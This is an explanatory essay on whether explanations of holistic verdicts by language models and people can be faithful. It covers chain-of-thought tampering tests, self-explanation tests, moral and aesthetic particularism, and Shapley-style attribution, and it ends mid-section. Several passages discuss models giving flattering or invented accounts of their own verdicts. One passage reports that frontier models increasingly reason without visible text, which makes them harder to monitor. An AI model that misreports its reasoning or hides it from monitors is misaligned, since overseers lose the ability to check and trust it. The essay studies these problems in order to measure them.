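# Explaining holistic judgments when there are no discrete reasoning steps

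## Holistic judgments and what counts as a faithful explanation

A holistic judgment is a verdict that a person or machine reaches by weighing a case as a whole, without intermediate results that someone else could check separately. Examples include many moral verdicts, a preference for one picture over another, and a loan officer's feeling that an application is risky. The verdict may be a choice, a score or a label.

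Column addition, unlike a holistic judgment, has discrete steps. Someone who adds 264 and 964 on paper gets 8 from the units, 12 from the tens, and 12 from the hundreds, including the carried 1. Each of these results can be checked separately, so if the total is wrong, a reader can find the column with the mistake. The person can explain how they got 1,228 by showing the columns, because those steps produced the total.

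The loan officer may say she was influenced by the applicant changing jobs twice in a year and being vague about a second mortgage, and she may be right. But she did not score each factor and add up the scores, so nobody can check her reasoning line by line. She may also be wrong about her own reasons without knowing it (psychologists use the word confabulation for sincere explanations that people make up after the fact). The same is true of someone who prefers the left-hand picture, or who finds an act wrong and then says why.

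Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now give all these kinds of verdicts and will explain any of them on request. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses the term "self-explanation" for a model's account of its own output, and the term also fits people. It is hard to find out whether a self-explanation is true when there were no reasoning steps to compare it with.

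### A verdict in one pass

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In one forward pass, these lists go through a series of layers, each of which updates every list by mixing in numbers from other tokens and applying weights learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. If the text describes a missed meeting and asks for a wrongness score from 0 to 10, the model gives its verdict in the next token, without writing any reasoning first.

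Researchers can calculate a verdict of this kind from a model's token probabilities. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) asked two models yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and other contested matters. They divided the probability of "Yes" and similar tokens by the combined probability of the Yes-like and No-like tokens. The resulting number, between 0 and 1, summarizes the model's judgment of a scenario several sentences long.

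The model computes many numbers between the input and the output, but none has a label such as "broken promise". One pass can also include real steps that we don't see. A model that adds 264 and 964 without writing anything may well compute the carried 1 in its layers, and from the outside this looks just like a holistic judgment. The term "one pass" is also becoming less precise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends the numbers through the same layers repeatedly, though this extra computation still produces no text (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

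Models can also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token comes from a new pass, which can use the tokens from earlier passes as input. The chain of thought therefore appears to contain written intermediate results.

### The missed meeting

Suppose a model scores how wrong it was for someone to miss a meeting, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10. A feature is any property of the case that could affect the verdict. Two features vary here: whether the person had promised to come, and whether an emergency kept them away. The model gives these four scores, each in a single pass.

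| | No emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Promise broken | 6 | 1 |
| No promise | 0 | 0 |

The broken promise adds 6 points when there was no emergency and only 1 when there was. This dependence of one feature's effect on another is called an interaction, and it is a large part of what people mean when they say they weighed a case as a whole.

Suppose a user asks why the person who broke a promise in an emergency got only a 1. The model could reply that it is acceptable to break a promise to attend a meeting if somebody has to go to hospital. That reply is a justification, meaning a reason to accept the verdict. Whether the reason is good is an ethical question, and it would be just as good if the model had picked the 1 at random.

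Or the model could reply that missing one meeting does little harm. This explanation is only plausible, though many readers would accept it. The same model gives a 6 to the same missed meeting when there is no emergency, and the small harm can't account for the difference.

A faithful explanation describes what produced the verdict. Here it would be something like "The broken promise alone would have meant a 6, and the emergency brought that down to 1," which matches the table. That sentence also reads as a fair justification and sounds convincing. People easily confuse describing the causes of a verdict, justifying it and persuading a reader because one sentence can do all three, but success at any one is weak evidence of success at the others.

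An explanation can also be unfaithful when it correctly describes how the score depends on the features of the case but invents the steps that produced it. For example, one could claim that the model started at 6 because of the promise and then subtracted 5 for the emergency, stopping at 0 if there was nothing to subtract from. That claim fits all four scores, but if the judgment was holistic, the model never arrived at a 6 in this case and never subtracted anything. A faithful explanation of a holistic judgment must therefore describe only which features mattered, how much, and in what combination.

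### Faithful and plausible

Researchers already had terms for this difference when Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping them apart in an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The paper calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many of their colleagues conflated the two or never said which one they were measuring.

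It is easy to build a system whose explanations are convincing but not necessarily faithful. A developer can collect explanations that people wrote for a certain kind of decision and train a text generator to imitate them. The generator will produce text that sounds like those explanations, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model whose decisions it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about courts, where a judge may see an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believe it shows how the model made the prediction. An explanation that is convincing but false may be the worst outcome in that setting.

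They concluded that people should not grade explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also concluded that correct answers should not be used to judge faithfulness, since mistaken verdicts have causes too. This second point is helpful for moral and aesthetic verdicts, which often have no agreed answer. However, explanations of such verdicts can't be tested the easy way, by checking them against knowledge of the world. Madsen and colleagues observe that this check works for self-explanations about facts but not for a model's opinions.

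Usefulness is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and distrust the rest, and their results would improve even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

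Their last recommendation was to stop treating explanations as either faithful or not. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where it doesn't match the model, and many critics at the time were doing so. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a set of similar cases. The missed meeting shows why this helps. "An emergency lowers the score" is accurate wherever there was a promise, but irrelevant where there was none, because the score is then 0 with or without an emergency.

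### Tampering with the chain of thought

If a model writes out its reasoning, one obvious check is to alter the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and had the assistant answer from what was left. They also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the assistant continue from there. In one algebra question, the right calculation was 24% of 30%. With the 24 changed to 20, the assistant got 6%, which was not among the options, and picked a wrong one.

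Two further tests checked whether the written reasoning might help through something other than its stated content. One replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same room to compute but no content, and accuracy did not rise. The other reworded the reasoning, which would have destroyed any information hidden in the phrasing, and accuracy hardly changed.

The model's reliance on its written reasoning varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On easy school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and accuracy was 96% with or without it. Larger models relied on the reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. People still use these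 tests, although the models are long out of date.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* is one place to see the underlying rule spelled out. That 2025 paper replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and scores its faithfulness as

F = 1 if the answer changes, F = 0 if it does not.

In the missed-meeting example, if the model writes a few sentences before it scores the case with the promise and the emergency, and we then replace those sentences with dots, it still gives a 1 because it could reach that score in a single pass. So F = 0, whether the sentences were nonsense about the weather or described the roles of the promise and the emergency exactly as the table has them. The rule measures whether the model used the text, and a model that makes its judgment in one pass doesn't use the text, whatever it contains.

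An explanation that a judge writes after the verdict can still be accurate, just as a driver can truthfully say an hour later that she braked because of a dog. Lanham and colleagues wrote that reasoning produced after the fact can still be faithful, and that reasoning produced beforehand is not guaranteed to be. To illustrate the second point, suppose the emergency leads a model to write "missing a meeting harms nobody", and the model then reads its own sentence and gives a 1. Corrupting the sentence changes the score, so the explanation passes the test even though it never mentions the emergency that led the model to write it.

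They also named the deeper problem, that they had no separate way of knowing the model's real reasoning. Tampering with a chain of thought can show that it had no effect on the answer. This is informative for a sum or an algebra problem, where the model is supposed to reach the answer through the written steps. A holistic judgment has no such steps, so the same result is less informative.

### Testing a self-explanation

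The alternative is to change the case instead of the text. Madsen and colleagues give an example in which the model Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. The user then asked for an edit to the résumé, of five words or fewer, that would change the answer to yes, and the model changed the degree to computer science. In a fresh session, where the earlier conversation could not influence the result, the model answered yes to the edited résumé, as the self-explanation implied it would. This test does not depend on whether the explanation helped produce the original no.

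Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing methods for evaluating faithfulness, including tests like this one, are "not suitable for self-explanations". They think so partly because they doubt self-explanations in general. A model generates its explanation by the same process as any other text, with no record of how it reached its verdict, and it may flatter the user or invent things. Asking for an explanation may even change the verdict.

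Lack of access is a reason to expect bad explanations, but it doesn't show that they are bad or that nobody can check them. Madsen and colleagues had already pointed out that a model's explanations will match its judgments, even without introspection, if it imitates people well enough in both.

Herrewijnen and colleagues' more specific objections concern assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in the older tests but did not endorse. One is that two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that even a single language model can give different answers and explanations when the same prompt is run more than once. This is true, and it is a good reason to run every case many times, but it seems a much weaker reason to give up on testing.

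Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar verdicts reflect similar reasoning. Language models are sensitive to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and removing a comma can change an output. But if removing a comma moved the score for the missed meeting from 6 to 4, the comma would be among the causes of the score, and an explanation that mentioned only promises would be incomplete. The difficulty is practical, because an experimenter who deletes the sentence about the promise also deletes some punctuation, and needs comparison cases to tell which deletion changed the score.

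For holistic judgments, the most serious objection is to the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. That assumption is false in the missed-meeting table, where removing the promise gives a contribution of 6 or 1, depending on the emergency. This counts against tests that change one feature and treat the result as a complete explanation, but not against tests that vary several features together.

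Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models often fill gaps using what they have already learned, and may still identify a review's sentiment after every emotional word has been removed. They concede that this can also be read as evidence that the test works, because if an explanation attributes the verdict to certain words and removing them doesn't change the verdict, the explanation was wrong. Their objection to artificial cases is stronger. Edited text can look odd enough to make a model refuse, or can contain patterns that the model exploits.

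They propose evaluating self-explanations by whether these help people make decisions. But they also grant that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so people still need a test of faithfulness. In a footnote, they leave simulatability tests out of their discussion. These tests measure how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the judge's verdicts on other cases.

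The best answer to them rests on that, and it appeared some months earlier. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. They compared observers' predictions with and without the explanation, for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between observers' unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy, depending on the model.

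Several of the objections apply less to this design. Most of the cases were real records of patients, employees and so on, differing in up to two features, so nobody had to mangle a text and features could change together. Mayne and colleagues also estimated the effect of randomness by calculating how well an ideal observer would do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Gemma 3 27B, the explanations closed 35% of the gap, and the ideal observer would have closed 91%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 36% and 78%. Unstable answers therefore explain some of the shortfall, but less than half of it in both models.

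In a post about the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say they care whether an explanation describes the reasoning, regardless of whether the explanation helped cause the answer. This is because they expect better models to do more within a single forward pass, and their explanations to be part of the cause less often. The forecast is holding up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes at most.

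Researchers can therefore measure something relevant about a self-explanation without knowing whether the model used it. It is less clear how far the positive results carry over to holistic judgments. Most of the data came from questions that have a true answer, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Mills and colleagues deliberately avoided such questions, because an essay on calculus would help anyone predict a competent model's answers to calculus problems even if its author knew nothing about the model. Mayne and colleagues' only set of moral dilemmas gave the lowest figure, 6% on average across models, compared with 43% for diabetes.

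Mills and colleagues treat prediction as a necessary condition for explanations that are both faithful and complete. A true but partial explanation ("the promise mattered") may not help an observer predict much. A false explanation can also lead to correct predictions. For example, an observer who believes that the model starts at 6 and subtracts 5 for an emergency will correctly predict every score in the missed-meeting table, though the model did no such subtraction. Ruling out that explanation requires evidence about the inside of the network.

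## Philosophical arguments over whether such judgments rest on general reasons

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether giving a reason for one verdict commits the speaker to anything about other cases. If a critic praises a vase for its thin neck, must a thin neck count in favour of every vase? If missing a meeting was wrong because of a promise to attend, does such a promise always count against staying away? Generalists say yes, at least for the most basic reasons, and particularists say no.

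An explanation could list the features that mattered and give each a fixed importance if the generalists are right, but any such list will be wrong about some cases if the particularists are right.

### Why no description guarantees grace

The classic particularist argument in aesthetics comes from the British philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), which separates two kinds of remark about a work of art. Anyone with normal eyesight can confirm that a painting uses pale colours and has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to see that it is graceful, balanced or garish. By taste Sibley meant an ability to notice such qualities, so his argument applies to calling a vase graceful, but not directly to liking one vase more than another.

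Sibley accepted that a vase is graceful because of its lines and colours. But he thought someone could accept any description of them, however full, without having to admit that the vase is graceful.

Many ordinary words have looser conditions than "square" does. "Intelligent" has no fixed definition, but playing chess well can count only towards it, and someone with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. Offer and acceptance make a contract unless there was fraud, duress or something similar, so once we rule those out, we know there is a contract. According to Sibley, "delicate" lacks even these looser conditions. Delicate things are typically pale, slim and gently curved, but so are insipid things, so an object with all these features may be insipid rather than delicate. Similarly, the regular metre that gives one poem its power may make another monotonous.

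He did allow rules that exclude a judgment. For example, a painting that consists of a few bars of pale blue and grey cannot be garish. He also conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently horrible description of a face might guarantee that the face is ugly.

Sibley denied that the problem was just complexity. Even if we had a name for every shade, he said, the colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. This argument defeats any rule that considers shades one at a time, but it is weaker against rules about combinations. His claim that the quality depends on "exactly this individual or unique combination" of colours and shapes is compatible with a rule too long for anyone to state.

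He also imagined a man without taste who hides this by working out rules from the things other people call delicate. The man would often say the right thing, but a slight change in an object could make his rules fail. Someone who studies a judge from outside is in much the same position, because rules that fit the judge's verdicts on familiar objects may fail on slightly altered ones.

### What critics do when they explain

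Critics do give reasons, so particularists need another account of what those reasons are for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) recounts, the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg proposed one in 1949. On his account, a critic who mentions the wavelike outline of a group of figures is telling us how to look, not relying on a principle that wavelike outlines improve paintings, which nobody believes. In Sibley's description, critics point at flecks of colour, try metaphors, repeat themselves and wave their arms, and they succeed when the other person sees the quality too.

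A critic can succeed in this way without faithfully explaining their own verdict. Sibley himself says that the feature which serves as the key "may not be the same for each person". A critic who was struck by the line of the shoulder in a drawing might get a visitor to see the drawing's grace by pointing to the wrist. The visitor would then see the grace but have a false idea of what produced the critic's verdict.

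One of Sibley's examples is easier to test. His critic says that the painting would have fallen flat if the painter had made one patch a lighter yellow and moved it to the right. Somebody could check this counterfactual claim by painting the altered copy and asking the critic about it.

### Beardsley's general canons

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that critical reasons had to be general. According to Jovanović (2015), in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*, both he and Sibley considered this a requirement of consistency, and both denied that a reason for praising one work could serve equally well as a reason for faulting another. If a critic praises one novel for being long and condemns another for the same thing, we want to hear more before we accept length as a reason for either verdict.

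Beardsley's solution was to look for features that always count in a work's favor. He settled on unity, complexity and intensity (roughly, how strongly a work expresses its qualities). In his view, an increase in one of these, with no loss in the other two, always makes a work better.

Beardsley knew that more specific merits vary from work to work. Avci (2022), in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*, gives Beardsley's example of exact perspective, which is a merit in a Rembrandt etching, while its absence is a merit in a Cézanne still life. Beardsley thought such specific merits and defects ultimately came under his three general ones. For instance, a critic may fault a play for covering thirty years because the long time span makes the play less unified.

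When a reason seems to count for an act in one case and against it in another, anyone can look for a more basic reason behind it that always counts the same way. Perhaps the basic reason against missing a meeting is that it lets down people who were entitled to rely on you, and an emergency reduces what they were entitled to.

Sibley puts "unified" first in his list of words that take taste to apply. Even if unity always improves a painting, someone still has to judge whether the painting is unified, and no list of its lines and colours settles that. "It is good because it is unified" would then state a general reason but leave most of the holistic judgment unexplained. The same is true of reasons that appeal to someone being "entitled to rely on you".

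Sibley accepted a weak kind of generality. In a later paper he observed that "good because it is comic" makes sense as it stands, while "good because it is yellow" needs further explanation. But he thought that comedy could still make a particular work worse, and that even Beardsley's three merits could do so when combined with certain other features. Whether this makes him a generalist depends on what is being asked. *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All* (Bergqvist, 2010) separates the question of whether there are principles at all from the question of whether a reason has the same effect in every case.

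Two later generalists proposed weaker principles than Beardsley's. Stephen Davies proposed principles that hold only within a type of art, such as Hollywood Westerns, and John Bender proposed principles that state only tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has shown that narrowing the type removes every exception, and that critics don't talk as if their verdicts were probabilities. Besides, a critic could learn such a principle only by first judging many works to be good without it.

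These are good objections to the view that critics reach their verdicts by applying principles. They matter much less to an observer who wants to describe the verdicts, because the observer can accept some exceptions and can say, as Davies does, which works the description is meant to cover.

### Dancy's holism and the emergency

In ethics, the leading particularist is Jonathan Dancy. His central claim, holism, is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) retells Dancy's example of a borrowed book. Having borrowed a book is normally a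 reason to return it, but not if the book turns out to be stolen.

Dancy distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. In the book story, the reason is that you borrowed it. The theft is a disabling condition because it stops the borrowing from counting as a reason. Other conditions enable a reason, strengthen it or weaken it. A joke may be worth making only if the audience will enjoy it, and more worth making if the mood is too gloomy.

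The emergency in the missed-meeting example could be either a rival reason or a disabling condition. If it is a rival reason, the promise counts against staying away as much as ever, but going to the hospital counts more in favour. If it is a disabling condition, the promise no longer counts, and the emergency is not itself a reason to stay away. The score fell from 6 to 1, not to 0, so if the emergency changed how much the promise counted, it only weakened the promise.

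The scores don't show whether the emergency outweighed the promise or made the promise hardly matter. Without a promise, the emergency made no difference, as one would expect if it only acts on promises. But the scale stopped at 0, so it couldn't record any credit for going to the hospital. A scale that ran from blame to praise could help to tell the two explanations apart. On that scale, a rival reason should produce some praise even without a promise, while a mere disabling condition should leave the score at 0.

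G. E. Moore had described something similar in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he called a whole an organic unity if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does bare consciousness, but consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy contrasts Moore's view that the parts keep their value wherever they occur with his own view that a part's value can change with its surroundings.

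In the missed meeting example, Moore's approach would keep the promise's contribution at 6 in both cases and add −5 for the combination of promise and emergency. On Dancy's approach, the promise contributes 6 without the emergency and 1 with it. The totals are the same, and both approaches describe an interaction in the mathematical sense. Dancy prefers his version because he sees a link between values and reasons, but that is an argument about ethics and does not explain how anyone arrived at a score.

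Opponents of holism can also redescribe the case by including the conditions in the reason, as Brad Hooker and several others propose. The whole reason against staying away would then be "she had promised, and nothing urgent prevented her from going", which can count equally wherever it occurs. Dancy rejects this. One worry is that whole reasons would be so long that the same one would rarely recur, and it would be doubtful that anyone ever acted on one. For someone explaining a verdict, though, it matters little whether the lack of an emergency is part of the reason or a separate condition, as long as the explanation mentions it.

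### Variation can follow rules

Holism does not rule out principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend generalism, point out that a reason can vary according to a rule. For example, "A broken promise scores 6, or 1 in an emergency" is a strict rule, but it gives the promise different weights in different situations. They find the same structure in Kant, who on their reading holds that the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

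Dancy replied that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answered that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness simply is pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure counts toward goodness except when it is malicious.

Particularists must therefore also claim that nobody could write the variation down. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) finds them claiming both that no finite statement specifies when a feature gives rise to a reason and that none specifies how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. He objects that if both claims are true, it is no longer clear what it means for something to "count in favour" of an act.

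### Learning right and wrong from examples

The main argument that there must be principles is about learning. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from how descriptive information changes our moral verdicts. For example, we hear that somebody broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we decide it was right. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

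People learn to make such judgments from a limited number of examples, and can then judge new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that could be described without moral words. The examples would be an arbitrary collection, and a learner could not tell whether a new act belonged in it. Since people do learn, there must be a pattern, and a statement of that pattern would be a moral principle.

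Jackson, Pettit and Smith attack the view that morality is "shapeless", meaning that no descriptive pattern unites the right acts. Defenders of this view, who draw on the philosopher John McDowell, can reply that there is something to learn, but that only people who share certain moral concerns can see it. On their account, a child learns to notice what is cruel in the examples without needing a formula for cruelty in non-moral terms. Sibley gives a similar account of how children learn aesthetic words. Children already respond to roses and sunsets, adults supply words such as "lovely", and the children then move on to less obvious cases without learning a rule. Tsu concludes in *Shapelessness and predication* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling argument against shapelessness.

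Generalists can answer that a learner may follow a pattern without being able to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that someone who already knew which acts were cruel might later discover what descriptive features those acts share. It is hard to settle whether such shared features exist just by thinking about the meaning of "cruel".

The argument from learning seems to show that competent judges have acquired something that fits into a finite brain. It doesn't show that what they acquired would be short if written out, or that it would use words like "promise" and "emergency". Part of their ability may be human reactions they had from the start.

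A pattern also doesn't require constant weights. The four scores for the missed meeting form a pattern that someone could learn from four examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could therefore accept that a reason can count for an action in one case and against it in another, and still insist that there are principles. Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* separates particularism about principles from particularism about reasons in this way. It also describes a weak version of particularism about reasons, in which some considerations vary and others always count in the same direction.

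In a related argument, McKeever and Ridge start from the premise that a person with practical wisdom can reliably judge a full range of new cases. They think this is possible only if a finite number of reasons and conditions work together in regular ways. Mark Schroeder objected in *A Matter of Principle* (2007), a review of their book and Dancy's, that they assume too much about how far practical wisdom extends. Uri Leibowitz suggested that practical wisdom is a broad skill that can still fail in utterly new circumstances. If so, a judge who seems to follow a principle in everyday cases may not follow it in strange ones.

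Hooker's best-known complaint is that particularism would be bad for us. Suppose your neighbour promises to help you next month, but thinks that her promise may stop mattering for reasons nobody can list in advance. You would be unwise to rely on her. Particularists see less value in principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. Hooker's complaint doesn't show that particularism is false, since a true view can have bad effects. But particularism raises a similar problem for explanations. If "because she had promised" implies nothing about any other case, real or imagined, a listener can't use it to predict anything and can't find out whether it is true.

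### What an explanation can still get right

In most of this debate, a reason is something that makes an act right or a painting good, rather than something that led a judge to a verdict. Whether Dancy is right about ethics therefore doesn't depend on whether actual judges add up points by a fixed rule or shift their weights from case to case. We can't learn how any given judge works from the philosophical arguments, but they do show that we shouldn't assume the weights are fixed without checking.

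Even if the particularists are right about everything, including the judge, the verdict still depends on features of the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that for particularists, an act's moral status depends on its morally relevant features in a particular context. Sibley likewise thought that grace depends on lines and colours, although no rule connects them. The claim "the promise mattered here" can therefore be true or false. In the emergency, removing the promise lowers the score from 1 to 0, so it did matter a little.

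This comparison also helps answer Berker's objection, at least for explanations of verdicts. "The promise counted against her" can mean that the verdict would have been milder without the promise. This claim about two cases makes sense even if there is no general rule for combining reasons.

The demand that a reason carry the same weight everywhere must be dropped. Averaging the promise's two effects doesn't solve the problem, because the average, 3.5 points, is wrong both with and without the emergency. Listing every possible case with its verdict would avoid such errors, but particularists and generalists agree that such a list would not be a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

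Varying weights are therefore another reason to assess faithfulness within a set of similar cases, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed, or for a single case. An explanation should also state which cases it covers, because "a broken promise adds 6 points" is true of missed meetings when there was no emergency but false as a general claim.

A generalization can still have exceptions within its stated range. "An emergency makes a broken promise less serious" seems to hold for missed meetings, but if she staged the emergency to get out of going, the broken promise may count for 6 again, or for more.

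## The mathematics of splitting a verdict among its features

Many tools for explaining a machine's verdict give each feature an attribution score, a single number for its share of the verdict, even when the judgment was holistic. The scores usually have to add up to the verdict minus a baseline, which is the verdict the model would have given without any of those features.

In the missed-meeting example, the baseline is 0, the score when there was neither a promise nor an emergency. The person who broke a promise in an emergency got a 1, so the scores for her promise and her emergency must add up to 1. Many pairs of numbers do that, such as 1 and 0 or 6 and −5, so we need a rule for choosing one.

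### The Shapley value

The most popular rule comes from the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who had earned them together. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the total. A player's share then depends on who joined earlier, so Shapley averaged each player's share over every possible order.

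For a verdict, the features take the place of the players. Two features can join in two orders:

- If the promise comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 6, and the emergency then lowers it from 6 to 1. The promise gets 6 and the emergency gets −5.
- If the emergency comes first, the score stays at 0, and the promise then raises it to 1. The emergency gets 0 and the promise gets 1.

The averages are:

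Promise: (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5

Emergency: (0 − 5)/2 = −2.5

They sum to 1, as required. With n features, the general formula for the score of feature i is:

score(i) = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] × [v(T and i) − v(T)]

Here v(T) is the verdict when only the features in the group T are present, t is the number of features in T, and the sum covers every group T that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. With two features it is always 1/2.

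Shapley's rule is popular largely because it is the only one that meets four simple conditions, or axioms. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls them efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the verdict minus the baseline. Symmetry means that two features with the same effect in every combination get the same score. Dummy means that a feature that never changes the verdict gets a score of 0. Linearity means that if one judge's verdict is always the sum of two other judges' verdicts, each feature's score for that judge is the sum of its scores for the other two.

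These are sensible conditions for dividing something up, but none of them requires a feature's score to equal the feature's effect in any actual case, and neither score in our example does. The promise's 3.5 is the average that was wrong both with and without the emergency. The emergency's score is −2.5, but it adds either 0 or −5. Someone who read the scores as effects would expect an emergency without a promise to be rated −2.5, which isn't on the scale.

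The list leaves out the interaction. To calculate it, take the verdict with both features, subtract the verdicts with only one of them, and add back the verdict with neither:

1 − 6 − 0 + 0 = −5

Shapley's rule gives half of this −5 to each feature. The promise's 6 becomes 3.5 and the emergency's 0 becomes −2.5, and a reader who sees only these results can't recover the original 6, 0 and −5.

For example, imagine a second, rather odd judge, who gives a 10 for a broken promise without an emergency, a 4 for an emergency without a promise, a 1 for both and a 0 for neither. The promise gets (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5 and the emergency gets (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5, as before. But for this judge, a promise makes missing the meeting *less* wrong in an emergency, lowering the score from 4 to 1. So we can't tell from the promise's 3.5 whether the promise counted for or against her in the case we are explaining.

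Tsai and colleagues give the general reason. The list contains one number per feature, but it would have to match the verdict for every combination of features. With ten features, ten numbers would have to match 1,024 verdicts.

### LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients

LIME, a tool from 2016, makes many copies of an input, hides random parts of each and records the model's outputs. It then fits a linear formula with a starting value and one weight per feature, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. If we fit such a formula to the four missed meetings, giving each equal influence, it starts at 1.25, adds 3.5 for the promise and subtracts 2.5 for the emergency. The result is off by 1.25 for each of the four scores.

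SHAP is a family of tools for estimating Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a verdict by adding up one number per feature. Exact Shapley values require the model's verdict on every combination of features, so SHAP usually uses a sample of combinations. One common version fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but gives the most weight to copies of the input with almost all or almost none of the features hidden.

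Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), works on inputs that can change gradually, such as the brightness of a pixel. The method moves the whole input in a straight line from a baseline (often a black image) to the actual picture. At each step it measures how steeply the output rises with each pixel's brightness. A pixel's score is its average slope multiplied by its total change in brightness. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to get within 5% of the exact answer.

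To apply integrated gradients to the missed meeting, we have to imagine half a promise and half an emergency, so let p and e run from 0 to 1. The formula 6p − 5pe matches all four scores in the table, and integrated gradients gives 3.5 and −2.5, the same as Shapley's rule. But 6p − 5pe² also matches all four scores, and for that formula the method gives about 4.3 and −3.3. Two models can therefore give the same score in every real case and still get different explanations because they score half-emergencies differently. With a language model, the straight line runs between lists of numbers that stand for words, and most points along it don't correspond to any text.

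*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also gave axioms for its method, integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples to the claim that no other method satisfied them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since supplied four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. This repairs the mathematics, but the scores are no more informative about interactions, which the 2017 paper stated it had not addressed.

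### What nobody can infer from the scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the problem extends well beyond odd judges with two features. Their main result covers any attribution method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. It does not directly cover LIME, whose weights don't have to add up to a particular total. The result also requires a moderately rich class of models, in which a model's behaviour close to a case can differ from its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

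Under these conditions, attribution scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. They can fail to show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, or what someone would have to change to get a different verdict.

An example with one feature shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two models score a missed meeting by how many hours' notice the person gave.

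| Hours' notice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Second model | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The person gave two hours' notice, and the baseline is no notice. Because notice is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be 4 − 6 = −2 for both models. But another hour's notice would have made the first model's verdict more lenient and the second's harsher.

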